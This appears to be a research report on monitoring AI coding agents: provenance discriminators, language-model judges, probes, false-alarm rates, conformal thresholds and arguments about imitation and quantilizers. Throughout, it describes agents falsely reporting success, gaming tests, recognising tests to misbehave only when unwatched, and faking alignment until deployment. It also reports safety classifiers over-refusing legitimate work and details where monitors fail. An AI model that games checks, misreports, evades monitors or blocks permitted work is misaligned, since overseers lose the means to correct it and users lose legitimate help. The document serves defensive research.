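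Advani's classifier also learns from labels, which record whether the agent completed its task. The study examined false success, in which an agent reports success but the records show otherwise. For example, a customer-service agent might tell a traveller that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. The 9,876 sessions included 616 cases of false success. The classifier counts words and two-word phrases and passes the counts to a set of decision trees.

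When flagging 10% of sessions, the classifier found 72% of false successes, and half its flags were wrong. The best language-model judge found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the two were tested on different samples. The reported precision implies that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and 45% of the judge's. At the judge's rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of sessions can find only 22% of the false successes.

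AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common the failures are. The classifier reached 0.83 on tasks it had not trained on, and the best judge reached 0.64. Advani does not say whether the 72% also comes from new tasks.

The judges rated sessions with confident closing phrases such as "has been processed" as more complete than sessions in which the agent admitted failure, although neither group had completed the task. The classifier could learn from the recorded outcomes that such phrases sometimes accompany failure. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

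| Monitor | What it learned from | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope (Zhong and colleagues) | Which group each run belongs to, which can be provenance | Not measured | Not measured |
| TraceAegis (Liu and colleagues), clinic tasks | Benign sessions | 96.3% | About 3% of benign sessions |
| TrajAD (Liu and colleagues) | Labelled artificial faults | 82.5% | 17.1% of flags |
| DriftNet (Pinjari and Saint-Germain) | Labelled artificial attacks | 98.5% | 1.5% of ordinary benign sessions |
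| False-success classifier (Advani) | Labelled outcomes | 72% when flagging 10% of sessions | 50% of flags |

These results come from test sets in which failures were far more common than one in 10,000, and precision would be much lower at that rate. Detectors of this kind can also lose accuracy on new tasks.

### Asking a model to judge

A prompted judge is a language model that reads a session and decides whether the agent misbehaved. It needs no training data and can consider the user's request, so it can directly judge whether the agent's behaviour was harmful.

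*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as judges on 3,010 answers and sessions. Each task came with one example of misbehaviour and one benign example, so a judge could not succeed just by recognising risky topics. The share of misbehaviour that judges missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The study focused on cheaper models, so the strongest judges now available may do better.

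Performance also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Judges most easily caught open violations, such as complying with a harmful request. Requiring judges to quote evidence reduced the number of these violations they missed but led to many more false alarms. Judges often missed cases in which a hint in the prompt had swayed the model towards a wrong answer. Quoting evidence helped little in these cases, perhaps because the influence was spread through the reasoning and not visible in any one sentence.

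Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter judge on labelled examples. Training on insecure code reduced the share of insecure code it missed from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But after training on the full set of 153,581 examples, it missed 70% of cases in which a model exploited loopholes in coding tasks in ways absent from the training data, up from 49% before fine-tuning.

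This result supports part of the argument for provenance training, since labelled examples of known misconduct can make a monitor worse at recognising new kinds. Yang and colleagues did not test a discriminator, so their result does not show that one would recognise new kinds better.

### Reading internal activity

Other monitors read the numbers a network computes as it runs. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a study in which probes detected that a model had read injected instructions, with an AUROC above 0.90 across eight models. They also cite a warning that near-perfect results can come from incidental differences between the examples. A probe that detects whether a model has read an injected instruction would also flag attacks that the agent resists.

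Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into readable text. For one such tool, natural language autoencoders, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own activity. An investigator could use one to look for a motive that the model never wrote down. Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less informative, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

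A provenance discriminator could in principle use the model's internal activity too, but fewer trusted sources would be suitable. Human engineers have no comparable record, and an older model's activity comes from a different network. Developers could record the current model's activity while it reads the engineers' sessions, but the discriminator might then learn to distinguish reading a session from producing one. Audited sessions of the same model avoid this problem because the model produced them itself.

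### What a discriminator could add

A discriminator is most useful for finding kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought to describe. A judge may label an unfamiliar exploit as routine, and a classifier trained on known failures may have had no examples of it. Comparing the agent's sessions with trusted ones can reveal the exploit if the agent uses it more often than the trusted source does.

Once a person has recognised the exploit, a judge may be able to look for it. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to the instructions of several judges. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and its detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have led the stronger judge to miss other forms of cheating. Developers should therefore test a revised judge on older kinds of misconduct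 before relying on it.

The second potential use is to select, with little computation, which sessions a slower monitor should read. If a classifier passed on 10% of the coding company's sessions, a 4-second judge would need 11 hours of computing time a day instead of 111. However, the judge would miss any harmful sessions that the classifier left out. If the classifier passed on 72% of the harmful sessions and the judge caught 80% of those, the two together would catch 58%. Checking a small random sample of the remaining sessions would help the company find out what the classifier is missing.

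The evidence for these two uses so far comes from separate systems. Hodoscope found an unknown exploit without harm labels, but it needs a language model to summarise every action. At 40 commands a session, the coding company would need four million summaries a day. Zhong and colleagues found that summaries from cheaper 2024 models were nearly as useful. The company could instead run the comparison on 1,000 sessions at a time, which would probably reveal a habit that appears in 2% of sessions but not one that appears in one in 10,000.

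Advani's classifier uses little enough compute to run on everything, but training it required labelled failures. A similar classifier trained to distinguish trusted behaviour from the agent's would not need those labels. However, McGovern and colleagues found that simple counts of words and phrases identify machine-written text very well, so the classifier would probably learn the agent's style first. Using audited sessions of the same agent as the trusted source would reduce that problem without adding a language-model call for every command.

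## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

When harm is rare, the usefulness of a monitor's flags depends mainly on its false-positive rate. Suppose the coding company, which has 10 harmful sessions among 100,000 a day, raises its monitor's detection rate from 70% to 90% while the false-positive rate stays at 1%. The monitor then flags 9 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones a day. Precision rises only from 0.7% to 0.9%, so reviewers still open about 112 sessions for every harmful one they find.

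Even if the monitor caught all 10 harmful sessions, precision would be only 1.0%. For half the flags to be right at 90% detection, the monitor could wrongly flag only 9 of the 99,990 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of 0.009%. If the company scores each command separately, the requirement is stricter: at 40 commands a session, 9 false flags a day is one in about 440,000 commands.

AUROC hides this problem because the company can only use thresholds with false-positive rates below about 1%. That range covers a hundredth of the area AUROC measures, so performance there can change AUROC by at most 0.01. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with 90% detection at a 1% false-positive rate has an AUROC of 0.995, and one with 90% detection at a 0.009% false-positive rate has an AUROC of 0.9998. The AUROCs differ by only about 0.005, but the first monitor's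 precision is 0.9% and the second's is 50%.

Accuracy can mislead even more because it depends on the share of safe cases in the test set. The guard model in *Jev-Guard* (2026) classified 85.2% of content-safety cases correctly but wrongly flagged 54.3% of the safe ones. Since it missed few unsafe cases, only about a quarter of the test cases must have been safe. On traffic that is almost entirely safe, the same model's accuracy would be about 46%.

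### Experience from computer intrusion detection

Designers of intrusion detectors, which search computer logs for signs of a break-in, faced this problem decades ago. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and falsely flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it falsely flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even though it still caught every intrusion.

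Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. In all the results for anomaly detectors, the false-alarm rate was at least ten times too high. The best detector of known attacks came close to the requirement, but detectors of this type caught far fewer attacks that were new to them.

In *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) ran a blind test of detectors for masqueraders, people who use someone else's account. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users. For 50 of these users, the first 5,000 commands served as a trusted profile, and the researchers inserted stretches of the other users' commands into the rest. Six methods then scored each block of 100 commands.

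| Method | What it examines | False alarms | Masquerader blocks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that few people use | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer sequences, or single commands where these are too new | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | How well new commands compress alongside old ones | 5.0% | 65.8% |
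| Sequence-match | Similarity to past runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| IPAM | How often it can predict the next command | 2.7% | 58.9% |

The first four methods in the table all exceeded their target false-alarm rate of 1%. Their designers had set the thresholds using users' earlier commands, and the same thresholds produced a higher false-alarm rate on later commands.

Updating the profiles made the compression method worse. The updates replaced a user's training data only after a stretch without alarms, so the average training score fell, and the threshold fell with it. Eventually, the method began to flag normal variation as a masquerade. A company that regularly resets its threshold using only unflagged sessions could have the same problem.

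Masqueraders produced 4.74% of the test data, so about 58% of the uniqueness method's alarms were correct. At the coding company's base rate, the same error rates would make only 0.3% of alarms correct. The masquerade problem is also easier than the company's in one respect, because a command from the wrong person is itself the offence, so establishing who issued it also establishes whether it is harmful.

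Later detectors improved. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* reports catching every masquerader in its own data with 1.4% false positives. At the coding company, that rate would still mean 1,400 false flags a day.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A monitor can use conformal p-values to meet a target false-positive rate without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution. This requires a calibration set, which is a sample of trusted sessions that the discriminator did not train on.

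1. Score the calibration sessions. Suppose there are 19.
2. Score a live session. Suppose its suspicion score is 0.93.
3. Count the calibration sessions that score at least 0.93. Suppose there is one.
4. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of calibration sessions plus 1. The p-value is (1 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.10.
5. Flag the session if its p-value is no larger than the target rate α. With α at 5%, this session passes.

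The method works because a harmless live session, if it comes from the same distribution as the calibration sessions, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first, which is the only way to get a p-value of 0.05.

A stricter false-positive target needs more calibration data. With 19 sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. A 1% target needs at least 99 sessions, and a 0.009% target needs about 11,100. With only the minimum number of sessions, the threshold is the highest calibration score, which varies a lot from sample to sample. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but about one set in seven of this size would give a false-positive rate more than twice the target.

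### Controlling the share of false discoveries

The company may care more about the share of its flags that are wrong than about the false-positive rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses p-values to choose which sessions to flag, while keeping the expected share of wrong flags at or below a target α. For m live sessions, it finds the largest k for which at least k p-values are no larger than αk/m, and flags the sessions with those p-values.

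For example, suppose the target is 20% and 10 live sessions have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and six higher values. The limits for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Three p-values fall below 0.06, but only three fall below 0.08, and the larger values of k fail too, so the procedure flags three sessions. If all 10 were harmless, about half a session on average would have a p-value of 0.05 or less, which is 17% of the three flagged.

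*Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2024) combines this procedure with a classifier that closely resembles the proposed discriminator. The method, AdaDetect, has four steps.

1. Split the trusted sessions into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Mix the calibration part with the live sessions, and train a classifier to tell the training part from the mixture.
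3. Use the classifier's scores to compute each live session's p-value against the calibration part.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The trusted calibration sessions go on the same side as the live ones in training, which ensures that the classifier treats a calibration session and a harmless live session alike. If it learned to separate calibration sessions from live ones, it would give live sessions higher scores just because they were live, and the p-values would be wrong. Mixing them dilutes any misconduct but does not change the ideal ranking, which still follows the density ratio.

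Marandon and colleagues prove that the expected share of discoveries that are false is at most α times the share of live sessions that come from the trusted distribution. The proof holds for any classifier, although a poor one will find fewer real novelties. They also show that hinge loss, a common alternative to cross-entropy, does not produce the ideal ranking.

AdaDetect needs a lot of calibration data when novelties are rare. With 100,000 live sessions, a 50% target and no idea how many flags to expect, the company would need more than 200,000 calibration sessions. If it could be sure of at least 18 flags, about 11,100 would be enough. The company would also have to retrain the classifier for each batch of live sessions, because those sessions are part of the training data. The method therefore suits a nightly review better than a monitor that must stop a command within seconds.

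### What the guarantee covers

AdaDetect defines a novelty as anything that does not come from the trusted distribution, so a flagged session that is new but harmless counts as a correct discovery. In the four-behaviour world, a list of 1,000 harmless long plans would satisfy the guarantee almost perfectly.

The calibration sessions must also match the agent's harmless behaviour. If the company calibrated on its engineers' sessions, the agent's style alone could make all 100,000 sessions count as novelties, and the company could flag every one without making a false discovery. If it calibrated on a random sample of the same agent's recent audited sessions, the p-values would come much closer to measuring what the company wants to know.

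Even then, the match can break when users bring new kinds of tasks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested an automatic warning for such shifts on four safety classifiers. It detected 91.5% of the shifts and gave false alarms in 5.6% of 800 comparison runs that had no shift.

The guarantee is also an average over many batches. When a batch contains no novelties, every flag is false, so a 50% target means only that the chance of raising any flag is at most one half.

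### What each false alarm costs

False alarms most visibly take up reviewers' time. At ten minutes a session, reviewing the 1,009 flags from the first example would take 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing the 18 flags from a monitor with 50% precision would take three hours.

If the agent has to wait for verdicts, monitoring also delays all users, including those whose sessions are never flagged. The 4-second judge described earlier would add 160 seconds to a session with 40 commands.

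A monitor that blocks actions automatically can stop legitimate work. *Parallax* (2026) tested a security system for agents on 50 ordinary development actions, such as writing files and installing packages. In its strictest setting, the system blocked 18 of them. A classifier trained on the text of prompt-injection attacks caused 14 of these errors, each with complete confidence. In the default setting, a second evaluator checked the types of action that the classifier often misjudged, and the system blocked none of the 50.

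Frequent false alarms also make reviewers less careful. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false, and at the coding company 99% of warnings would be false.

False alarms can also fall unevenly across users. If 1% of users work in an unusual way and the monitor flags half of their sessions, the overall false-positive rate can still be 1%, provided the rate for everyone else is about 0.5%. In the experiment by Schonlau and colleagues, false alarms often came in long runs, and the users affected tended to differ from one method to another. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), a report from a meeting on open AI systems, warns that safety classifiers often flag content related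 to marginalised groups too readily.

Biologists are another example. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless sequences and none of the toxins. A company should therefore measure false positives separately for different groups of users and kinds of work.

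### Finding the cheapest threshold

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes a detector useless. Putting a price on each kind of error gives a way to choose between these extremes. Let C_F be the cost of a false flag and C_M the cost of missing a harmful session. The expected daily cost at the coding company is

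99,990 × (false-positive rate) × C_F + 10 × (1 − detection rate) × C_M.

Write π for the base rate, and h(s) and g(s) for how common a score s is among harmful and harmless sessions. The odds that a session with score s is harmful are then π·h(s) to (1 − π)·g(s). Flagging the session saves C_M if it is harmful and wastes C_F if it is not, so the company should flag it when

h(s)/g(s) > (C_F/C_M) · (1 − π)/π.

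If one session in 10,000 is harmful, the last factor is 9,999. If a false flag costs $10 (roughly ten minutes of a reviewer's time) and a missed harmful session costs $10,000, the company should flag any session whose score is at least 10 times as common among harmful sessions as among harmless ones.

The table shows the rule's solutions for the monitor with 90% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, again assuming bell curves of equal width. A false flag costs $10 throughout.

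| Cost of a miss | Ratio h/g needed | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Flags a day | Precision | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 0.10% | 70% | 110 | 6% | $4,000 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 0.73% | 88% | 739 | 1.2% | $19,500 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 3.6% | 96% | 3,571 | 0.3% | $71,200 |

Low precision can therefore be worth accepting. If the company tightened this monitor's threshold to a 0.009% false-positive rate, the monitor would catch only 45% of harmful sessions. At $10,000 per miss, the daily cost would be about $55,600, nearly three times the minimum.

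The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful session they open. If reviewers with 739 flags a day became careless and recognised only half of the harmful sessions they opened, the daily cost would rise to about $63,400. The stricter threshold, which produces 110 flags a day, would cost about $30,900 a day if reviewers stayed fully attentive, and would then be the better choice.

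A discriminator's score estimates P/T, not h/g, so the company would have to audit sessions at different scores to learn how often they are harmful. This is slow because a borderline session at the $10,000 threshold has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, so reviewers might read 1,000 of them and find one that is. The company can therefore estimate only roughly where the cheapest threshold lies.

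### Reviewing flags in two stages

A second monitor can remove many false alarms before people see them. Suppose a language-model judge reads the 1,009 flagged sessions, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones. People would then see about 8 harmful and 10 harmless sessions. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 45%, while the overall detection rate would fall from 90% to 81%.

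But this assumes that the judge errs as rarely on the harmless sessions the first monitor flags as on harmless sessions in general. These flagged sessions are often strange or badly executed, and the judge may flag them for the same reasons. If it flags 20% of them, people will see 200 harmless sessions and precision will be only 4%.

Different detectors can also miss the same cases. In the experiment by Schonlau and colleagues, the four methods they compared most closely often either all raised an alarm when a masquerader was present or all failed to. Another method of the same kind would have caught few of the masqueraders that the others missed.

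*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that monitors with different inputs overlap less. It describes classifiers built for Anthropic to stop users from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On attempted attacks, scores from a probe that reads the main model's internal activity correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers. The coding company might likewise pair a discriminator that reads commands with a judge that reads the conversation.

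### Using safe sessions to find false alarms

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, developed a method for ranking alarms by how likely they are to be false. They studied four combinations of three existing monitors and two collections of agent sessions, and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false.

The method starts with 40 sessions per combination that raised no alarm and that people have verified as safe. The alarms have no labels. A simple classifier trained to separate the two groups would mostly learn what triggers the monitor, because the monitor accepted all the safe examples. Yan and colleagues correct for this in several steps.

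1. Train a classifier to tell the safe examples from the alarms, and shift the safe examples' features towards the boundary between them. The boundary shows what the monitor selects and not what is harmful.
2. Train ranking models to place the safe examples, partly shifted in this way, above the alarms. Reduce the penalty on alarms that look safe, so that training does not push them to the bottom.
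3. Train several such models, then train one final model on the ordering they agree on.
4. Adjust the order using similarities to safe sessions from related tasks and comparisons between alarms.

The test contained 510 alarms, 239 of them false. Each method ranked the alarms by how likely they were to be false. Of the new method's top 27, an average of 22.67 were false, compared with 17.00 for the best earlier method of this type and 18.00 for a 7-billion-parameter language model that judged each session again. Ranking by the monitors' own scores gave 12.00, slightly fewer than the 12.7 expected from a random order, so lowering or raising the monitors' thresholds would have done little to separate false alarms from real ones.

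Like the discriminator proposal, this method learns from trusted sessions and an unlabelled pool. However, it only reorders alarms that another monitor has already raised, and Yan and colleagues discard none of them.

The new method would save the coding company less work than these results suggest. When 99% of flags are false, false alarms are easy to find, but the company needs to find the few real ones. The method's average AUROC was 0.617. If its scores followed a bell curve, discarding the half of the queue that looked safest would lose about a third of the real alarms. The method could be more useful for improving the monitor, since developers can see from the false alarms at the top of its list which harmless behaviour the monitor misjudges.

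### False-flag rates and computing costs in production

Some safety classifiers already have false-positive rates far below 1%. Anthropic reported that its earlier constitutional classifiers refused 0.38% of live queries and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that system and compared it with three newer designs.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the rebuilt earlier system | Share of live queries refused |
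|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for what it flags | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a separate classifier for what it flags | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last design ran as a test on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without blocking anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the separate classifier, and the combined score would have led to refusals for 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals would have been correct, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

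At that rate and with 90% detection, the coding company would have about 50 false flags a day and a precision of 15%. Anthropic's classifiers show that rates well below 1% are possible, but a provenance discriminator may not achieve them, because those classifiers learned from labelled examples of a narrow category of harm and judged single exchanges. If the company checked each of a session's 40 commands, and each check had an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, about 2% of harmless sessions would be flagged at least once.

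Some users may also get more false alarms than the low average suggests, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

First stages that use little compute make it more practical to check everything. The design with the probe used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that reads both prompt and answer. Monitoring agents for misalignment can still take a lot of compute. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had extended such monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost".

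## Policies that can adapt to the monitor

The detection and false-positive rates discussed so far assume that the policy behaves the same way whether or not it is monitored. But a policy can start to pass a monitor without becoming safer. Developers may have trained it against the monitor's score, or tested successive versions until one passed. The policy may also detect when it is being monitored and behave differently.

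### Training, selection and awareness

As in adversarial imitation, a policy trained against a monitor's score can improve that score either by behaving better or by exploiting the monitor's mistakes. Developers can create this pressure by accident if they drop flagged sessions from the next version's training data, because the monitor still influences that version even though its score is never part of a reward. One concern OpenAI lists for its internal system is how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate or evade.

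A company that selects a model version because it passes the monitor may be selecting a misaligned version that the monitor misses. This can happen even if no version was trained against the monitor or learned anything about it. Suppose 10% of misaligned versions happen to pass. If the company trains 20 versions independently and all are misaligned, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

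A policy may be able to reason about being watched without ever having encountered this monitor. It could know from its training data that companies monitor agents, then look for signs that a session is a test and misbehave only when it judges that nobody is checking. This is a particular problem for a provenance discriminator because it learns from recorded sessions of the policy. If the policy behaves well in all of them, the discriminator has no examples of its later misconduct.

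Keeping the score out of training protects against a policy that has learned to fool the monitor, and limiting the number of retests protects against lucky passes. Neither precaution helps with a policy that can recognise a test.

### The argument from indistinguishability

Adapting to a discriminator could also make a policy safer, because a policy can pass a good enough discriminator only by behaving like the trusted source.

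In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this idea as a game. Hugh, a person, performs a task. Arthur, an AI system, tries to produce output that looks like Hugh's. Eva, another AI system, guesses which of them produced each output, and Arthur loses a point whenever Eva is right.

1. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic.
2. If Eva can recognise catastrophic consequences, they are a sign that Arthur chose the action.
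3. Arthur loses by being recognisable, so its only incentive is to avoid such consequences.

Arthur also chooses actions only for their effect on Eva's guess, not for their effects on the world, so Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely. He adds that the system could reject any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's, which is close to using a discriminator as a deployment monitor.

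In this game, Hugh also tries to look like Arthur while still completing the task. Christiano explains why in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, using a video game in which only the human can learn to collect stars. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human, so an agent trained to fool her may chase stars and end up with very few points. To fix this, the human stops collecting stars and Eva trains again. A coding company could likewise ask its vetted engineers to work in the agent's format and drop habits that identify them as human. That would remove some of the harmless differences that otherwise dominate the discriminator's score.

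In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning to human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept extinction. An AI system that gained control and accepted extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to distinguish from one. Since training pushes an advanced imitator to be indistinguishable from people, they conclude that it would very likely not cause extinction.

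The conclusion is limited to acts that people never commit. Engineers do sometimes tamper with tests, so a perfect imitation of them would too.

### What the argument assumes

Christiano's argument works only if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action. If Arthur can write code with a security flaw too subtle for Eva to notice, the flaw does not affect Eva's guess, and Arthur has no incentive to leave it out. A discriminator therefore needs to be roughly as capable as the policy, at least at judging the consequences of its work. Judging work may be easier than doing it, but a small classifier chosen because it adds only a millisecond of delay is unlikely to be able to judge a frontier model's code.

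Even a very capable discriminator receives only the policy's outputs, not its intentions. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that whether misalignment is intentional depends on both the session and the agent that produced it. One agent might fail a test of dangerous capabilities by mistake, while another fails it deliberately to hide what it can do. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies a related problem. A sensor can show a reassuring picture because all is well or because someone has tampered with it. ARC looks for ways to tell these cases apart by the different processes inside the model that lead it to predict the same picture.

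Two identical sessions do the same damage, so a monitor that only has to prevent harm in the current session does not need to account for the policy's intentions. Those intentions matter for predicting how the policy will behave in later sessions. A policy could match the trusted source until a rare occasion when misbehaving would achieve something, and its earlier sessions would not reveal that risk.

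For any kind of behaviour, the policy's rate can exceed the trusted source's by at most V, the total variation distance between them. If the best possible classifier is right 50.1% of the time on equal numbers of sessions from each source, V is 0.002, and up to 200 of the coding company's 100,000 daily sessions could contain harmful behaviour that the trusted source never shows. To lower this limit to one session in 500,000, the company would have to establish that no classifier could do better than 50.0001%, which would take more precision than any realistic test could provide.

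Christiano raises another objection in *Against mimicry*, which is that when perfect imitation is impossible, becoming less distinguishable can make a policy worse. In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. Its designers want it to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never does that, so the robot is hardest to distinguish from the person when it fails every time.

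### Cohen and Hutter's replies

Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments that an advanced imitator could be dangerous. Their longest reply concerns an argument they adapt from Hubinger and colleagues, who discussed reinforcement learning rather than imitation. In the adapted version, a goal-directed process arises inside the network and realises that imitating people well during training will protect it from being changed. It therefore imitates them until deployment, then pursues its own goal.

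Their first reply is that such a process would have no reason to form the necessary beliefs. During training, the network receives a context, predicts what a person would do, and has its parameters adjusted. The process never observes its outputs affecting the outside world, so a simple model in which nothing exists after the current computation explains everything it has observed. To plan for deployment, it would need a more complex model that its experience does not support.

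Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove the goal-directed process. To pass as human, the network must contain some part that works out what a person would do. The goal-directed process contributes only by approving that part's answer every time, and a constant "yes" would do this equally well. Training would therefore tend to replace the process or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on how designers build the network. Shared parameters between the two parts would complicate the argument, though they expect the same pressure to apply.

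Another of the six arguments, from David Krueger, does not depend on deception. In some situations, human actions might look like the best possible way to reach a goal. An imitator could learn to pursue that goal as effectively as possible and then, in a similar situation, do something no person would. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to fit all of its data. A model that acts like a person in most situations but like a perfect planner in a few would be needlessly complicated, and even very thorough human work is easy to distinguish from perfect planning.

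These replies offer little reassurance about a coding agent trained partly by reinforcement learning. During training, the agent runs commands and receives their results, so it observes its actions changing something outside itself. The same is true in adversarial imitation when the policy acts in an environment and a discriminator rewards it. Cohen and Hutter themselves exclude agents trained to plan for long-term reward, which they consider far more dangerous than imitators.

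### What staying unflagged costs the policy

A limit on the density ratio gives a more precise guarantee than indistinguishability, and it does not depend on the policy's intentions. Let c(x) be the harm done by session x, which is never negative. If P(x) is at most k times T(x) for every session, then

Σ P(x) · c(x) ≤ k · Σ T(x) · c(x), summed over all possible sessions x.

The policy's expected harm is therefore at most k times the trusted source's. This bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, as long as the ratio covers the whole session. The argument uses only the largest ratio, whereas the chi-squared theorem described earlier uses the average ratio and a correlation between two rewards.

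Jessica Taylor used this reasoning in 2016 to propose the quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the trusted source's actions by expected reward and keeps the best ones, which together make up a share q of the trusted source's behaviour. It then picks among them at random, in proportion to how often the trusted source would choose each. Every remaining action becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so k is 1/q. *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that developers can adjust q to suit their tolerance for risk, since a smaller q makes the agent more effective and more dangerous.

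When q is 5%, k is 20. If the trusted source causes a serious loss in one session in 10 million, the policy's rate can be at most one in 500,000. At 100,000 sessions a day, the policy could cause up to one serious loss every five days on average, compared with one every 100 days for the trusted source.

A ratio of 20 corresponds to a suspicion score of 20/21, or 0.952. If an ideal discriminator matches the current policy and the company blocks every session above that score, the sessions that get through satisfy the limit. To do some kind of harm without being flagged, a policy must then do it no more than 20 times as often as the trusted source.

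The policy also stops doing some good work. In the earlier example, engineers find the real cause of a difficult bug in 2% of sessions and the agent finds it in 60%. To stay below a ratio of 20, the agent would have to find it in less than 40% of sessions.

The limit is much weaker for common faults. If engineers tamper with tests in 0.1% of sessions, the agent could tamper in 2%, or 2,000 sessions a day, and stay within the limit. Christiano's robot that always drops the blocks is exactly at the limit, because it fails 20 times as often as the person. The robot that stacks them slowly exceeds the limit for every k, because the person never stacks them that way.

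### Where the limit fails

Freezing the discriminator breaks the guarantee, because a frozen score stays the same when the policy starts doing something more often. In the four-behaviour world, the harmful sessions C had a ratio of 10 and a suspicion score of 0.909, so they would fall below a threshold of 0.952 and get through. If the policy later did C in every session, the true ratio would be 10,000, but each session would still score 0.909. To enforce the limit, the company would have to keep retraining the discriminator on current sessions or count how often each kind of behaviour occurs.

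The company can also only estimate the ratio. If its estimate of T for some behaviour is 100 times too high, a limit of 20 on the estimated ratio allows a true ratio of 2,000. A policy trained to maximise reward within the limit will tend to find such errors, because the limit restricts it least where they occur.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies this problem for a policy trained to earn reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from a learned imitator of the trusted source. An imitator trained on limited data gives some strange actions too much probability in new situations, because the data don't rule out the trusted source taking them. The policy can then take those actions with only a small KL penalty. Staying close to the imitator is therefore weaker protection than staying close to the trusted source itself.

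The paper's remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the trusted source and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, one model of the engineers might give a 70% chance that they edit the code next and a 30% chance that they run the tests, while another gives 50% to each. The pessimistic imitator would then edit with 50% probability, run the tests with 30%, and ask for help with the remaining 20%.

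If the imitator includes enough models, a penalty based on it is at least as strict as one based on the true trusted source. But it may be impossible for any policy to stay close to such a cautious imitator, so the policy must also be allowed to decline to act. A coding agent built this way would interrupt its users more often.

The guarantee also depends on how often the trusted source causes harm, which demonstrations alone may not establish. If 10,000 trusted sessions contain no serious loss, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Multiplying by 20 gives a limit of 0.6%, or 600 of the company's daily sessions. To claim a rate of one in 500,000, the company would need much longer records, such as years of incident reports covering comparable work.

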